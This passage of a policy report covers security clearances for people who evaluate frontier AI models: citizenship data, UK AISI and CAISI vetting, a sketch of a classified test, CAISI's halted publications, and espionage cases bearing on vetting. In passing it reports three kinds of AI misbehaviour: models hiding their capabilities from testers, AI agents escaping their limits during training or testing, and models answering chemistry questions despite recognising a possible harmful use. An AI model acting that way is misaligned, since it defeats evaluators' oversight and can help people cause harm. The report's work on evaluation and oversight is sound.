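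The most useful citizenship figures come from two tables based on a 2023 government survey of people with doctorates from US universities. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by occupation and citizenship status* groups people by job, and its *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* groups them by field of study.

| Source | Who it counts | Measure | Result |
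|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Zhuang | NeurIPS 2019 authors at US institutions | Country of first degree | US 31%, China 27%, Europe 11%, India 11% |
| MacroPolo | NeurIPS 2022 authors at US institutions | Country of first degree | US and China together 75% |
| NCSES, by job | 76,900 computer and information scientists with doctorates | Citizenship | Born citizens 37%, naturalised 33%, non-citizens 30% |
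| NCSES, by field | 36,350 workers with doctorates in computer and information sciences | Citizenship | Born citizens 36%, naturalised 32%, non-citizens 32% |

China accounted for 38% of the 2022 figure, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, which leaves 37% for people with American first degrees. Neither conference study can show how many authors are eligible for a clearance, because some people with foreign degrees are Americans and some with American degrees are foreign students who stayed.

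The survey can answer that question only for computer scientists in general. It leaves out people with foreign doctorates and the many engineers at AI companies who have no doctorate. Leading AI researchers may also be younger than the average computer scientist and so have had less time to become citizens. If only one in five of the foreign-trained authors in the 2022 sample had become citizens, the eligible share would be about 50% instead of the survey's 70%.

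Almost half of the citizens in the survey's job figures are naturalised. They are eligible for clearance, but many will have parents or siblings abroad, so the foreign influence guideline will affect more applicants in computer science than in most other fields.

The UK has no comparable public count of machine learning researchers by nationality or length of residence. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that the UK has only a small share of the world's AI talent. Excluding even a few dozen experts could therefore matter more there than in the United States.

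### Immigration changes since 2025

The eligible share is much smaller among new graduates. Temporary visa holders earned 62% of US computer science doctorates in 2022, according to NCSES's *Share of research doctorates, by citizenship status and field of degree*. Citizens and permanent residents together earned the other 38%, so fewer than four in ten graduates could apply for a clearance straight away.

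Many of the rest may become eligible if they stay and become citizens. Of the temporary visa holders who earned US doctorates in computer and mathematical sciences between 2010 and 2012, 63% were still in the country in 2021, according to NCSES's *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12* (2024). Getting permanent residence can take many years, and a permanent resident usually has to wait another five before applying for citizenship.

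Recent immigration restrictions will mostly affect clearances in the 2030s. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreign workers. Researchers deterred by the fee would not have been eligible for a clearance for years.

A second measure has a faster effect because it delayed people who were about to become eligible for clearances. In December 2025 the immigration service put pending applications, including those for citizenship, on hold for nationals of countries under travel restrictions, such as Iran.

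No published data yet show how many AI researchers these changes have kept out. Earlier evidence is mixed. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, despite visa restrictions and prosecutions of Chinese scientists. But Sheehan and Zhuang also found signs that more Chinese researchers now choose not to come to the US. Fewer arrivals would eventually mean fewer naturalised citizens, who make up a third of the computer scientists in the survey.

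### Cleared people who already have machine learning skills

There is no public count of people who have both a clearance and machine learning skills. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) used to publish the number of people eligible for classified access, but the latest public figure is for 2019, according to ClearanceJobs. About 4.2 million people were eligible in October 2015, ExecutiveGov reported. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* separated people who were using their access from those who were only eligible, but neither total can be used to work out how many could test a language model.

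AI experts with clearances work for defence contractors, national laboratories and federally funded research centres, and some have left government for AI companies. More than half of the people with science and engineering doctorates in American defence-related industries are foreign-born, according to a 2022 Institute for Progress report cited by the Association of American Universities. Not all of them hold clearances, but the figure suggests that foreign birth does not keep scientists out of defence work.

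Experience with machine learning in defence may not transfer directly. Someone who has trained software to recognise vehicles in satellite images would need time to learn how to elicit dangerous answers from a chatbot or tell whether it is hiding what it can do.

Former officials could start quickly if they left government recently. Executive Order 12968 requires agencies to restore a former employee's eligibility, after a records check, if she left government no more than two years ago and had an investigation within the previous five years. Once either limit has passed, she may need a new investigation.

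### From 1,000 experts to 63

Without a count, a rough calculation can still show which stages exclude experts. It starts by assuming that 1,000 people in the United States can evaluate frontier models. That is well above Brundage and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred specialists at evaluation organisations, but AI companies and universities have others who could do the work.

| Step | Assumed share | Basis | People left |
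|---|---|---|---|
| Are US citizens | 70% | Survey of computer scientists with doctorates | 700 |
| Are willing to go through vetting and accept lifelong secrecy duties | 40% | Guess | 280 |
| Can take time off and have no disqualifying conflict of interest | 25% | Guess | 70 |
| Receive a clearance | 90% | Guess, set below the overall 98% because many applicants will have foreign ties | 63 |

Little evidence exists on the two middle steps, willingness and availability. Some experts will object to working with security agencies, and others will not want to report their foreign contacts or submit their writing for approval. Few experts are available because so many work for the companies under review. Of the 87 Chinese-origin researchers who stayed in the United States, 41 worked at companies, more than half of them at seven large technology firms. Most of the rest were professors, who could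 advise for a few days but might struggle to leave their students for months.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Low value | People left | High value | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 50% | 45 | 75% | 68 |
| Willingness | 20% | 32 | 60% | 95 |
| Availability | 10% | 25 | 40% | 101 |
| Receiving a clearance | 80% | 56 | 98% | 69 |

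Availability affects the estimate most, followed by willingness. The steps multiply together, so doubling any one share would double the result, and the ranking depends on how widely each share could vary. Citizenship and approval rates have some data behind them and cannot vary much, while availability could plausibly be 10% or 40%. The estimate ranges from 8 people with every assumption at its low value to 176 with every assumption at its high value.

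Dropping the citizenship rule would raise the central estimate of cleared reviewers from 63 to 90. Doubling availability, perhaps by paying reviewers well and protecting their jobs while they are away, would raise it to 126. A government that wants more cleared reviewers should therefore begin with the terms it offers them, which it can change more easily than the citizenship rule, in place since 1995.

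A pool of 30 reviewers on two-year terms would need 15 new people a year. If the first 30 came from the 63, the other 33 would run out in a little over two years unless former reviewers returned or new experts qualified. The 63 would also have to cover hacking, biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons and model behaviour, and some of those fields might have only a handful of people.

### Arguments over excluding non-citizens

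The counterintelligence case for the rule is that foreign citizens can pose a greater risk even if they are no less honest than Americans. A foreign government has more ways to put pressure on its own citizens, and some governments claim a legal right to their help. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, for example, requires citizens to support intelligence work. American investigators may also be unable to check an applicant's history in a country that will not cooperate. If a foreign reviewer leaked, she could go home, and her government might refuse to send her back for trial.

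These reasons are strongest for citizens of rival states and much weaker for citizens of close allies. Limited access authorisations already reflect this difference, because they limit access according to what the United States would release to the person's country. But the ban on Top Secret access for contractors' employees who are not US citizens applies whichever country they come from.

Some restrictions now apply to unclassified work as well. Under the Department of Energy's *DOE O 142.3C* (2026), officials assess the counterintelligence risk from foreign visitors and researchers at national laboratories. A separate law bars citizens of certain countries from specified facilities, so a non-citizen reviewer might be unable to join even the unclassified part of a laboratory's test.

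Excluding non-citizens also weakens safety reviews. If frontier evaluators resemble computer scientists in general, the government loses nearly a third of them regardless of skill. It also loses people who know how models behave in other languages or how a foreign group might use them. A test team of only U.S. citizens could fail to notice that a safeguard that works in English doesn't work in Mandarin.

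The rule can discourage citizens too. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Several high-profile prosecutions of Chinese researchers had collapsed by then. A naturalised citizen who remembers those cases may decide not to give the government a list of her relatives, which would lower the share of eligible experts willing to apply.

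The security argument for citizenship rules is stronger for the government's secrets than for a developer's. KrASIA reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta have many Chinese employees working on AI development. A non-citizen employee may help train a model, but the rules stop her from seeing the government's test of it because the test may reveal what intelligence agencies know. If a government also required clearances for reading a developer's own risk reports, it would shut reviewers out of files that the company already shows to non-citizen employees.

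Non-citizens can keep examining developers' files under private contracts while cleared Americans work on the classified tests, unless the developer or export controls exclude them. Agencies could also involve non-citizens in those tests by keeping the test software and practice questions unclassified and restricting only the questions that contain real secrets.

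## Cleared staff in government AI testing institutes

A government can avoid clearing outside reviewers by having its own cleared staff examine the evidence and report their findings. UK AISI and CAISI both partly work this way. They test models before release, and some of the people involved can use intelligence that METR and Apollo never see. The public then has to rely on what the government publishes. In June 2026, reports emerged that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its assessments.

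### Vetting levels at UK AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*. AISI says on its *Careers* page that vetting varies by role and that some jobs need none.

The AI Security Institute sets its strictest clearance requirements for work on chemical and biological risks, in the open call *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* and the August 2026 advert *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. It asks for much less in a similar open call, *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*. Its requirements fall in between for a team that studies how people could lose control of AI agents, advertised in *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*.

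| Post | Vetting | UK residence or nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Any post in the chemical and biological team | Developed Vetting | Five of the last ten years in the UK |
| Scientist testing biological models, August 2026 | Security Check, then Developed Vetting | Normally five years for the first and around ten for the second |
| Researcher on AI agents, early 2026 | Security Check preferred; Developed Vetting possible | Two years for the first and around five for the second |
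| Hacking and autonomy specialists | Basic pre-employment checks; eligibility for a Counter-Terrorist Check preferred | Possibly any nationality |
| Director, June 2026 | Security Check | UK and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work, and many Europeans |

The institute sponsors the clearances of people it hires for the chemical and biological team, so they avoid the search for a sponsor that delays reviewers at nonprofits. Some of its scientists need deeper vetting than the director, who leads its work with the national security agencies. However, the director's job advert may list only the minimum clearance for appointment, with Developed Vetting to follow.

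The residence rules for Developed Vetting are inconsistent. A biologist who moved to London six years ago could apply under the open call but might rule herself out after reading the August advert. The difference may reflect departments' flexibility over residence.

Nationality matters less in the UK than in the United States. UK AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, so a foreign researcher could test an unreleased model's hacking skills for the British government without a clearance. The chemical and biological team has been stricter. In its 2025 advert *Research Scientist*, the institute described Developed Vetting as "largely restricted to UK nationals". Earlier, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised a lead post in the same field for UK nationals only. The team's 2026 adverts set residence conditions and do not repeat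 that restriction. The application form for the August post asks, without giving a reason, whether candidates are citizens of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, which share intelligence with one another.

The institute's links with the intelligence agencies are growing. Its hacking team works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In August, its chemical and biological team planned to work more closely with the security services over the next year than it ever had. The job adverts show which clearance each post requires, but not how many of the 200 staff hold each one.

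### CAISI and the TRAINS task force

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It therefore depends heavily on specialists from other agencies.

Government testing also depends on developers agreeing to lend their models. CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed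 so testers can see what the model itself can do. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, did not break down the total by model or say how many of the tests were classified.

The specialists come through a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members are experts from different agencies who give CAISI regular feedback. Evaluators from across government can join the tests, and the agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments.

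There is no public count of CAISI staff who hold clearances, or of the levels they hold. A classified test requires someone with a clearance, but that person could be a nuclear weapons scientist cleared by her own agency, so CAISI could run such tests with few cleared employees. The drawback is that its uncleared staff might build the software for a test and never see the result.

CAISI is also looking for ways to keep secrets that do not depend on vetting people. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions a partnership with the nonprofit OpenMined to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods worked well enough, an agency might run secret questions on a company's model without either side seeing the other's material.

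### A classified test from start to finish

Public accounts of classified tests leave out most of the steps, but *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes UK AISI's ordinary testing method. The institute wrote it before changing its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Suppose its chemical and biological team applies that method to an unreleased model, using Secret intelligence about a group that wants to make a nerve agent. The points about Secret material below are inferences from how governments protect it.

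1. **Planning.** Before the model arrives, the team writes the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft report, and senior researchers and outside advisers review them. The intelligence shows which steps the group has already mastered, so the team can concentrate on the ones where a model would help. Any adviser who reviews those tasks needs a clearance too.
2. **Access.** The developer supplies the version it plans to release and another that does not refuse harmful requests. The institute restricts the work to a named list of people and uses one code name for the company and another for the exercise.
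3. **Testing.** Automated questions take a few days. If the answers are worrying, the team tries harder to draw out the model's abilities, which takes another week or two. The deepest tests last several weeks and can include comparing people who use the model with people who don't. Secret questions cannot go to the developer's ordinary servers, even if it promises not to record them, so the model has to run on computers approved for Secret material.
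4. **Scoring.** Experts or a second AI model mark the answers against a written guide. The guide contains the correct answers, so it has to stay on the secure computers, along with the model that does the marking.
5. **Reporting.** Cleared officials can read the full result. The developer gets whatever its staff may see, which might be a warning about one stage of production without the intelligence behind it. UK AISI said it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that could bear on national security.

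If the model raised concerns at every stage, the whole process could take longer than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for a US review. Preparing tasks in advance saves time, but setting up a secure copy of the model could take extra time.

### What clearance adds to the test

Threat information is probably the most valuable thing that clearances add to testing. Without it, testers have to guess what an attacker knows, and they may spend weeks on a step the attacker has already solved. UK AISI notes that detailed risk models often need highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm. But nobody has published a comparison of tests designed with and without this information, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

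Clearance matters less for keeping test questions secret. Models can learn the answers to widely shared tests, which makes their scores misleading, but a company can withhold questions without classifying them. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, did this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the roughly 30 models Scale tested generally got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use. Uncleared readers can learn all this without seeing the questions. Classification is necessary only when a question would reveal a secret.

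Cleared staff can also talk frankly to intelligence officers. For example, they can ask why the NNSA put a particular warning sign on the list it gave Anthropic. These conversations do not always require the highest level of vetting, since UK AISI's hacking team works with the National Cyber Security Centre even though the institute requires only basic checks for many of its posts.

### The halt to CAISI's assessments

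Outside reviewers could compare their own results with CAISI's published assessments. On 26 June 2026 Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its assessments. He cited a *Wall Street Journal* article published on 9 June, a week after the president signed Executive Order 14409.

Budd supported a larger role for the NSA and accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology, but he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His main example was CAISI's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models it had assessed publicly in September 2025 and on 1 May 2026. Those reports helped American businesses avoid unsafe models and let other researchers build on the findings.

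The administration has said little publicly about its reasons. The *Journal*'s headline linked the change to growing national security concerns, and there is a reasonable case for caution. A detailed assessment can show attackers which model to use and which safeguards fail. Developers may also be more willing to lend their models voluntarily if bad results stay private.

These arguments are stronger grounds for removing details from the reports than for stopping them. CAISI had been publishing assessments of Chinese models that contained no American developer's secrets. If those reports were unclassified, nobody needed a clearance to read them, so clearing more outside reviewers would not replace what the public lost. The Federation of American Scientists argued in October that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" when it could ask for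 verifiable evidence.

### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit

The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models by the beginning of August and kept it confidential. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". In September the White House had still not indicated when it might publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results or even disclose that it took place.

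The public therefore learns about reviews mainly when a company chooses to mention them. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process was "productive". Outsiders cannot tell whether the government found a serious problem. Readers might take his statement to mean that the review proved Astra safe, though Altman did not claim this. UK AISI has warned that the science is too young for an independent test to certify a model as safe.

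On 3 September Hale reported that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that challenges what it sees as abuses of government power, was suing federal agencies over the framework. The group alleged that the administration could be using the framework to hide manipulation of AI and corruption. The allegation is hard to disprove while the framework is secret. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another nonprofit, made a narrower argument in a letter urging the White House to release the framework. Tim Harper of the center said the public had a right to know how the government interprets the law.

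Supporters of secrecy can argue that the framework helps the government prepare for new hacking tools and was never meant to certify models for the public. Semafor's columnist takes roughly this view and suspects there is little to hide yet, although he concedes that nobody would trust secret tests for drugs or cars. This argument does not justify keeping the rules on what happens after a bad result secret, because developers need to know them to comply.

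### Changes at CAISI since October

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name follows an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

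The centre still publishes advice, and on 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their limits during training or testing. The practices recommend that developers bring in independent outside auditors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The government is therefore encouraging companies to use outside auditors while withholding its own assessments.

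Its leadership has also been unstable. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*) and based on a report in The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, both addressees of Budd's letter. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

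The Associated Press reported that, according to two former officials, the administration had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre the extra influence and money it needs. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

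### Whether institute staff count as outside reviewers

Institute staff are outside reviewers in the basic sense that they examine safety evidence and do not work for the developer. Taxpayers fund them, so a bad result does not put their salaries at risk, as it might for a private evaluator who needs the developer's next contract. They still depend on the industry to some extent, because developers lend their models voluntarily and can stop. CAISI is also meant to be the industry's main point of contact in the US government, which could make it reluctant to offend the companies it tests.

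Cleared staff at these institutes are not independent of the government, which may have its own reasons to keep quiet about a result. Officials may want to promote American AI companies, use a model for intelligence work or avoid admitting that they let a dangerous one through. A CAISI employee who thinks the public should see an assessment has no equivalent to METR's agreed right to object publicly when Anthropic removes something from its report. The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect colleagues who still work there.

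Clearances do not seem to be the main cause of this silence. UK AISI requires Developed Vetting for its whole chemical and biological team, but it has still published a report on trends in frontier AI, which found that models had passed expert baselines in biology, chemistry and hacking. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect, so uncleared researchers elsewhere can use it too. But British ministers could also restrict what the institute publishes. Its staff are civil servants, and the chemical and biological team says it shares its findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments.

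Government testers are best placed to check claims that depend on secret intelligence, such as whether a model would help a particular group build a weapon. A reviewer employed by neither the developer nor the government is needed to judge whether the government's own threshold is sensible and whether officials acted on a warning.

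## Whether background investigations predict or prevent leaks

Background investigations probably prevent few leaks by themselves. In two US studies of people who spied or stole defence secrets, most offenders already held a clearance. Only one study looked at intent, and few of its offenders seem to have taken their jobs in order to steal. A clearance might also deter vetted people through the threat of prison, or help the government detect those who later leak. The evidence about detection is better than the evidence about deterrence, but it mostly concerns computer logs, watchful colleagues and undercover agents.

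### Why screening flags mostly honest people

Spies are rare among people with access to secrets, so a fairly accurate screening test can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed lie-detector screening at the Energy Department's laboratories, shows this with an imaginary group of 10,000 employees that includes 10 spies.

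The council assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The council thought polygraph screening could not be that accurate. It then compared a strict pass mark with a lenient one. The last two rows of the table follow from its figures.

| | Strict pass mark | Lenient pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
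| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Spies among those who fail | 1 in 201 | About 1 in 20 |
| Spies among those who pass | 1 in 4,197 | About 1 in 1,245 |

The share of spies among those who fail depends on the proportion of spies in the group (*p*), the proportion of spies who fail (*s*) and the proportion of loyal employees who fail (*f*).

Share of failures who are spies = (*s* × *p*) ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

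With the strict pass mark, *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, so about 0.5% of the people who fail are spies. For half of them to be spies, *f* would have to fall to about 0.08%, 200 times lower. The lenient pass mark sorts more than 99.5% of the group correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be right for about 99.9%.

Spies may be much rarer than 1 in 1,000. In an older article on why Americans spied, Taylor and Snow estimated that fewer than 1 in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. At that rate, the strict test would fail about 20,000 loyal people for every spy it caught. Their estimate excludes careless disclosures and leaks to the press, which are probably a greater risk than treason among people reviewing AI safety evidence.

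The same arithmetic applies to the American AI experts who could be cleared and available, roughly estimated at 63. If 1 in 1,000 such people were spies, the chance that the group contained at least one would be about 6%. The strict test would fail about ten honest experts, a sixth of a pool that is already too small.

Many clearance holders never take a polygraph. Background investigations, interviews and record checks provide information that a polygraph cannot. The National Research Council thought combining techniques should in theory work better, but found no serious studies of whether it does. It recommended that agencies treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further.

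Giving everyone who failed the strict test a second test with the same error rates would still leave far more loyal employees than spies under suspicion. If the two tests' errors were unrelated, about 6 spies and 256 loyal employees would fail both. Investigators can do better by looking for hard evidence, such as unexplained bank deposits, but that works only for someone who has already done something wrong, not for an applicant who becomes a spy five years later.

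The research behind these tests is also weak. In all 57 studies that the council used to measure polygraph accuracy, examiners could ask about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Only one field study, which was flawed, dealt directly with vetting job applicants. The council also cited evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups may react in ways that look like lying. Naturalised scientists who already fear racial profiling could therefore be more likely to fail.

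### Refusals and the adjudicative guidelines

About 98% of decisions are favourable, so officials refuse roughly 200 people in every 10,000. If ten of those 10,000 were spies and officials refused all ten, the other 190 people refused would be harmless. There is no public evidence that refusals are nearly that accurate. Refused applicants never get access to the secrets, so nobody can find out whether they would have leaked them.

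The best available research on the adjudicative guidelines starts with known offenders. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of offences connected with removing Defense Department material without permission. It broke the 13 guidelines, as issued in 2005, into 75 disqualifying factors and checked which ones matched each person's behaviour before arrest.

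All 83 people matched at least one factor, but the most common matches described the crime itself. For example, 81 had broken rules on protecting information, which an adjudicator could not have known beforehand. Problems that an investigator might find in advance were less common. The guideline on finances matched 21 people, the alcohol and drug guidelines 12 each, and the sexual behaviour guideline 11. Money was the most common motive, but the researchers attributed it to greed, not debt, so a credit check would have revealed little.

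The study cannot show whether foreign ties predict offending, because it has no comparison group of honest clearance holders. Not counting spy handlers, 44 of the offenders, more than half, had a relative, friend or colleague abroad who could have exposed them to pressure. If a similar share of honest clearance holders had such contacts, foreign ties would not help predict who offends.

### When offenders turned

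The same Defense Department research centre published a longer history of American spies, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017). It covers 209 people, a few of whom died, defected or received immunity before a court could convict them. The two studies probably share many cases, so they don't independently confirm each other.

| | Herbig | Jaros and colleagues |
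|---|---|---|
| People | 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences | 83 people who removed Defense Department material |
| Period | Began spying 1947–2015 | Arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 138 | 53 |
| Did not hold one | 62 | 17 |
| Clearance unknown | 9 | 13 |
| Leading motives | Since 1990, money (28%) and divided loyalties (22%) | Money (40 people) and ideology (25); some had several motives |

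Among offenders whose clearance status is known, 69% of Herbig's group and 76% of the other group held a clearance when their offenses began, so most had passed the government's checks. These figures do not show that clearances cause spying, because cleared people have far more access to secrets.

Jaros and colleagues found that only nine of the 83 people they studied had sought a particular job in order to steal. They found no evidence of such a plan for the other 74 and concluded that the great majority decided to steal after they were hired. The study does not establish when each person decided, so some may have done so between taking the job and receiving a clearance. But for 20 of them, a setback at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance, contributed to the decision, and an investigation completed years earlier could not have found it.

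Screening can also fail against people who already plan to spy when they apply. Cuban intelligence recruited Walter Kendall Myers and told him to look for work that would give him access to secrets. He got a State Department post in 1985, with a Secret and later a Top Secret clearance. According to Herbig, Myers and his wife spied for Cuba for 30 years without payment. A reviewer working for a foreign government could likewise have a clean record and no debts.

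Money was a motive for 45% of those who began spying in the 1980s but only 28% of those who began after 1990, and 68% of the later group received no payment. Over half of the later group were 40 or older when they began, so many would have passed their first vetting long before. The proportion of spies without a clearance rose to 43%, partly because prosecutors increasingly charged people with other offences, such as acting as a foreign agent.

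Clearance levels may do more to limit what offenders can take than to identify them. In the 23 cases where Jaros and colleagues could compare clearance level with the material taken, no one took anything classified above their own level. The sample is small, but restricting access works against every kind of leaker, including those no investigator would have suspected.

### What vetting missed in four cases

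Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of secret files in 2013. A private company had reinvestigated him for the government in 2011. Press reports at the time said that a later official review had found the reinvestigation inadequate. The investigators had not properly checked his account of an earlier security violation, and they had got significant information from only two people close to him, his mother and his girlfriend. A better investigation might have raised doubts about him, but Snowden said he acted because he objected to mass surveillance, an objection that many loyal employees share. He now lives in Russia, beyond the reach of the American charges against him.

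Jack Teixeira's case involved more obvious warnings. He was a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who began posting classified documents to a chat group in 2022. He had received his Top Secret clearance in 2021, although his school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons and threats, and the local police had denied him a firearms permit because of those remarks. In September 2022, colleagues saw him taking notes from classified intelligence. Supervisors told him to stop and later warned him again, but he kept his access. An Air Force inquiry found that members of his unit had not fully reported what they knew to security officials. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the files spread to other websites and reached the press, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

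Nathan Laatsch, who joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2019, held a Top Secret clearance and worked in the part of the agency that looks for insider threats. He was allegedly unhappy with the Trump administration (DiMolfetta 2026, *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*). In March 2025 he offered secrets to a friendly foreign government. Prosecutors say he hoped for citizenship and did not need "material compensation" (Gokmen 2026, *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*).

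Laatsch copied information from his workstation onto notebook paper by hand and sometimes hid the notes in his socks or lunchbox, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*. An undercover FBI agent replied to his offer and collected the files. Laatsch pleaded guilty in August 2026. His own approach to the foreign government exposed him, and public accounts do not say whether vetting had ever raised a concern about him.

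The most recent person convicted is Jian Zhao, an army supply sergeant in Washington state who held a clearance. He pleaded guilty on 23 November 2026 to conspiring to gather and transfer national defence information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Active-Duty U.S. Army Sergeant Pleads Guilty in Conspiracy to Gather and Transfer* (2026). JNS's *US Army sergeant pleads guilty in scheme to sell military info* reports that a former soldier recruited him and that he once sold a set of military hard drives to a buyer in China for $10,000. The scheme ran from about November 2021 until agents arrested him in March 2025. Prosecutors have not said publicly what led them to him, but no check on him ended the scheme in its first three years.

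In all four cases, the person had a clearance and legitimate access to a building or computer system. Only Teixeira had an obvious public warning in his record before he was cleared, and adjudicators could reasonably have treated it as a teenager's behaviour. Later warnings about him were much stronger because they concerned how he handled secrets.

### Penalties and deterrence

Penalties for cleared offenders can be severe. Abraham Lemma, a contractor with Top Secret clearance who sent secrets to Ethiopia, has agreed to serve between 10 and nearly 22 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026). Under Laatsch's plea agreement, both sides will recommend 11 to 18 years, although a judge could impose a life sentence. Zhao faces up to 10 years. Other sentences have been shorter. Korbein Schultz, a former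 army analyst, got seven years in 2025, and two Chinese agents who had recruited American troops got 30 months each in October 2026, according to News' *US Army sergeant pleads guilty to selling defense secrets to China* (2026).

These sentences show what happens to people who were not deterred. Jaros and colleagues found that 16 of their 83 offenders had prepared for possible arrest, for example by obtaining a foreign passport, so those people knew the risk and took it anyway. Their cases don't show that the threat of punishment fails in general, because the sample excludes everyone it deterred, and nobody can count the people who considered leaking and decided against it.

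The National Research Council's findings on polygraph screening offer some indirect support for deterrence. The council judged that screening probably discourages violations and some bad applicants, and prompts some people to confess, because people believe it works. A clearance could have a similar effect on a reviewer who signs a lifelong promise of secrecy after months of questions about her life. The council also warned that too much faith in screening can make managers relax other precautions. A developer that relaxed controls for cleared reviewers could therefore have more leaks.

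Part of the threat of prosecution doesn't depend on holding a clearance. Of the 62 people in Herbig's study who had no clearance, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access and 16 passed on unclassified information. The main espionage laws protect "national defense" information and date from 1917, before the government had its present classification system. A clearance adds a signed acknowledgement of the rules, which makes it harder for an offender to claim ignorance, and the prospect of losing a career that requires a clearance.

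### How offenders are caught

*Be Aware*, a guide to espionage detection on Military.com, lists four main ways the United States catches spies: informants inside foreign intelligence services, routine counterintelligence monitoring, tips from friends or spouses, and the spies' own mistakes. Periodic background checks are not on the list. Detection can take decades, as when the FBI arrested Robert Lipka in 1996, 30 years after he left the NSA.

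Jaros and colleagues could establish the time from start to arrest for 79 thefts. Of these, 32 lasted two years or less and 11 lasted more than ten. In 32 of the 83 cases, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. A quarter of the offenders had talked to someone uninvolved about what they were doing. The researchers concluded that such warning signs are more useful than the adjudicative guidelines for deciding when to intervene.

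Vetting has sometimes detected a spy. Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995. The result prompted surveillance and an inquiry into his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. But Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, spied for Cuba for about 17 years. Cuba gave her practice polygraphs during her training in 1985. Herbig describes both cases. Nicholson's case supports using a polygraph to decide whom to investigate more closely, as the National Research Council recommended.

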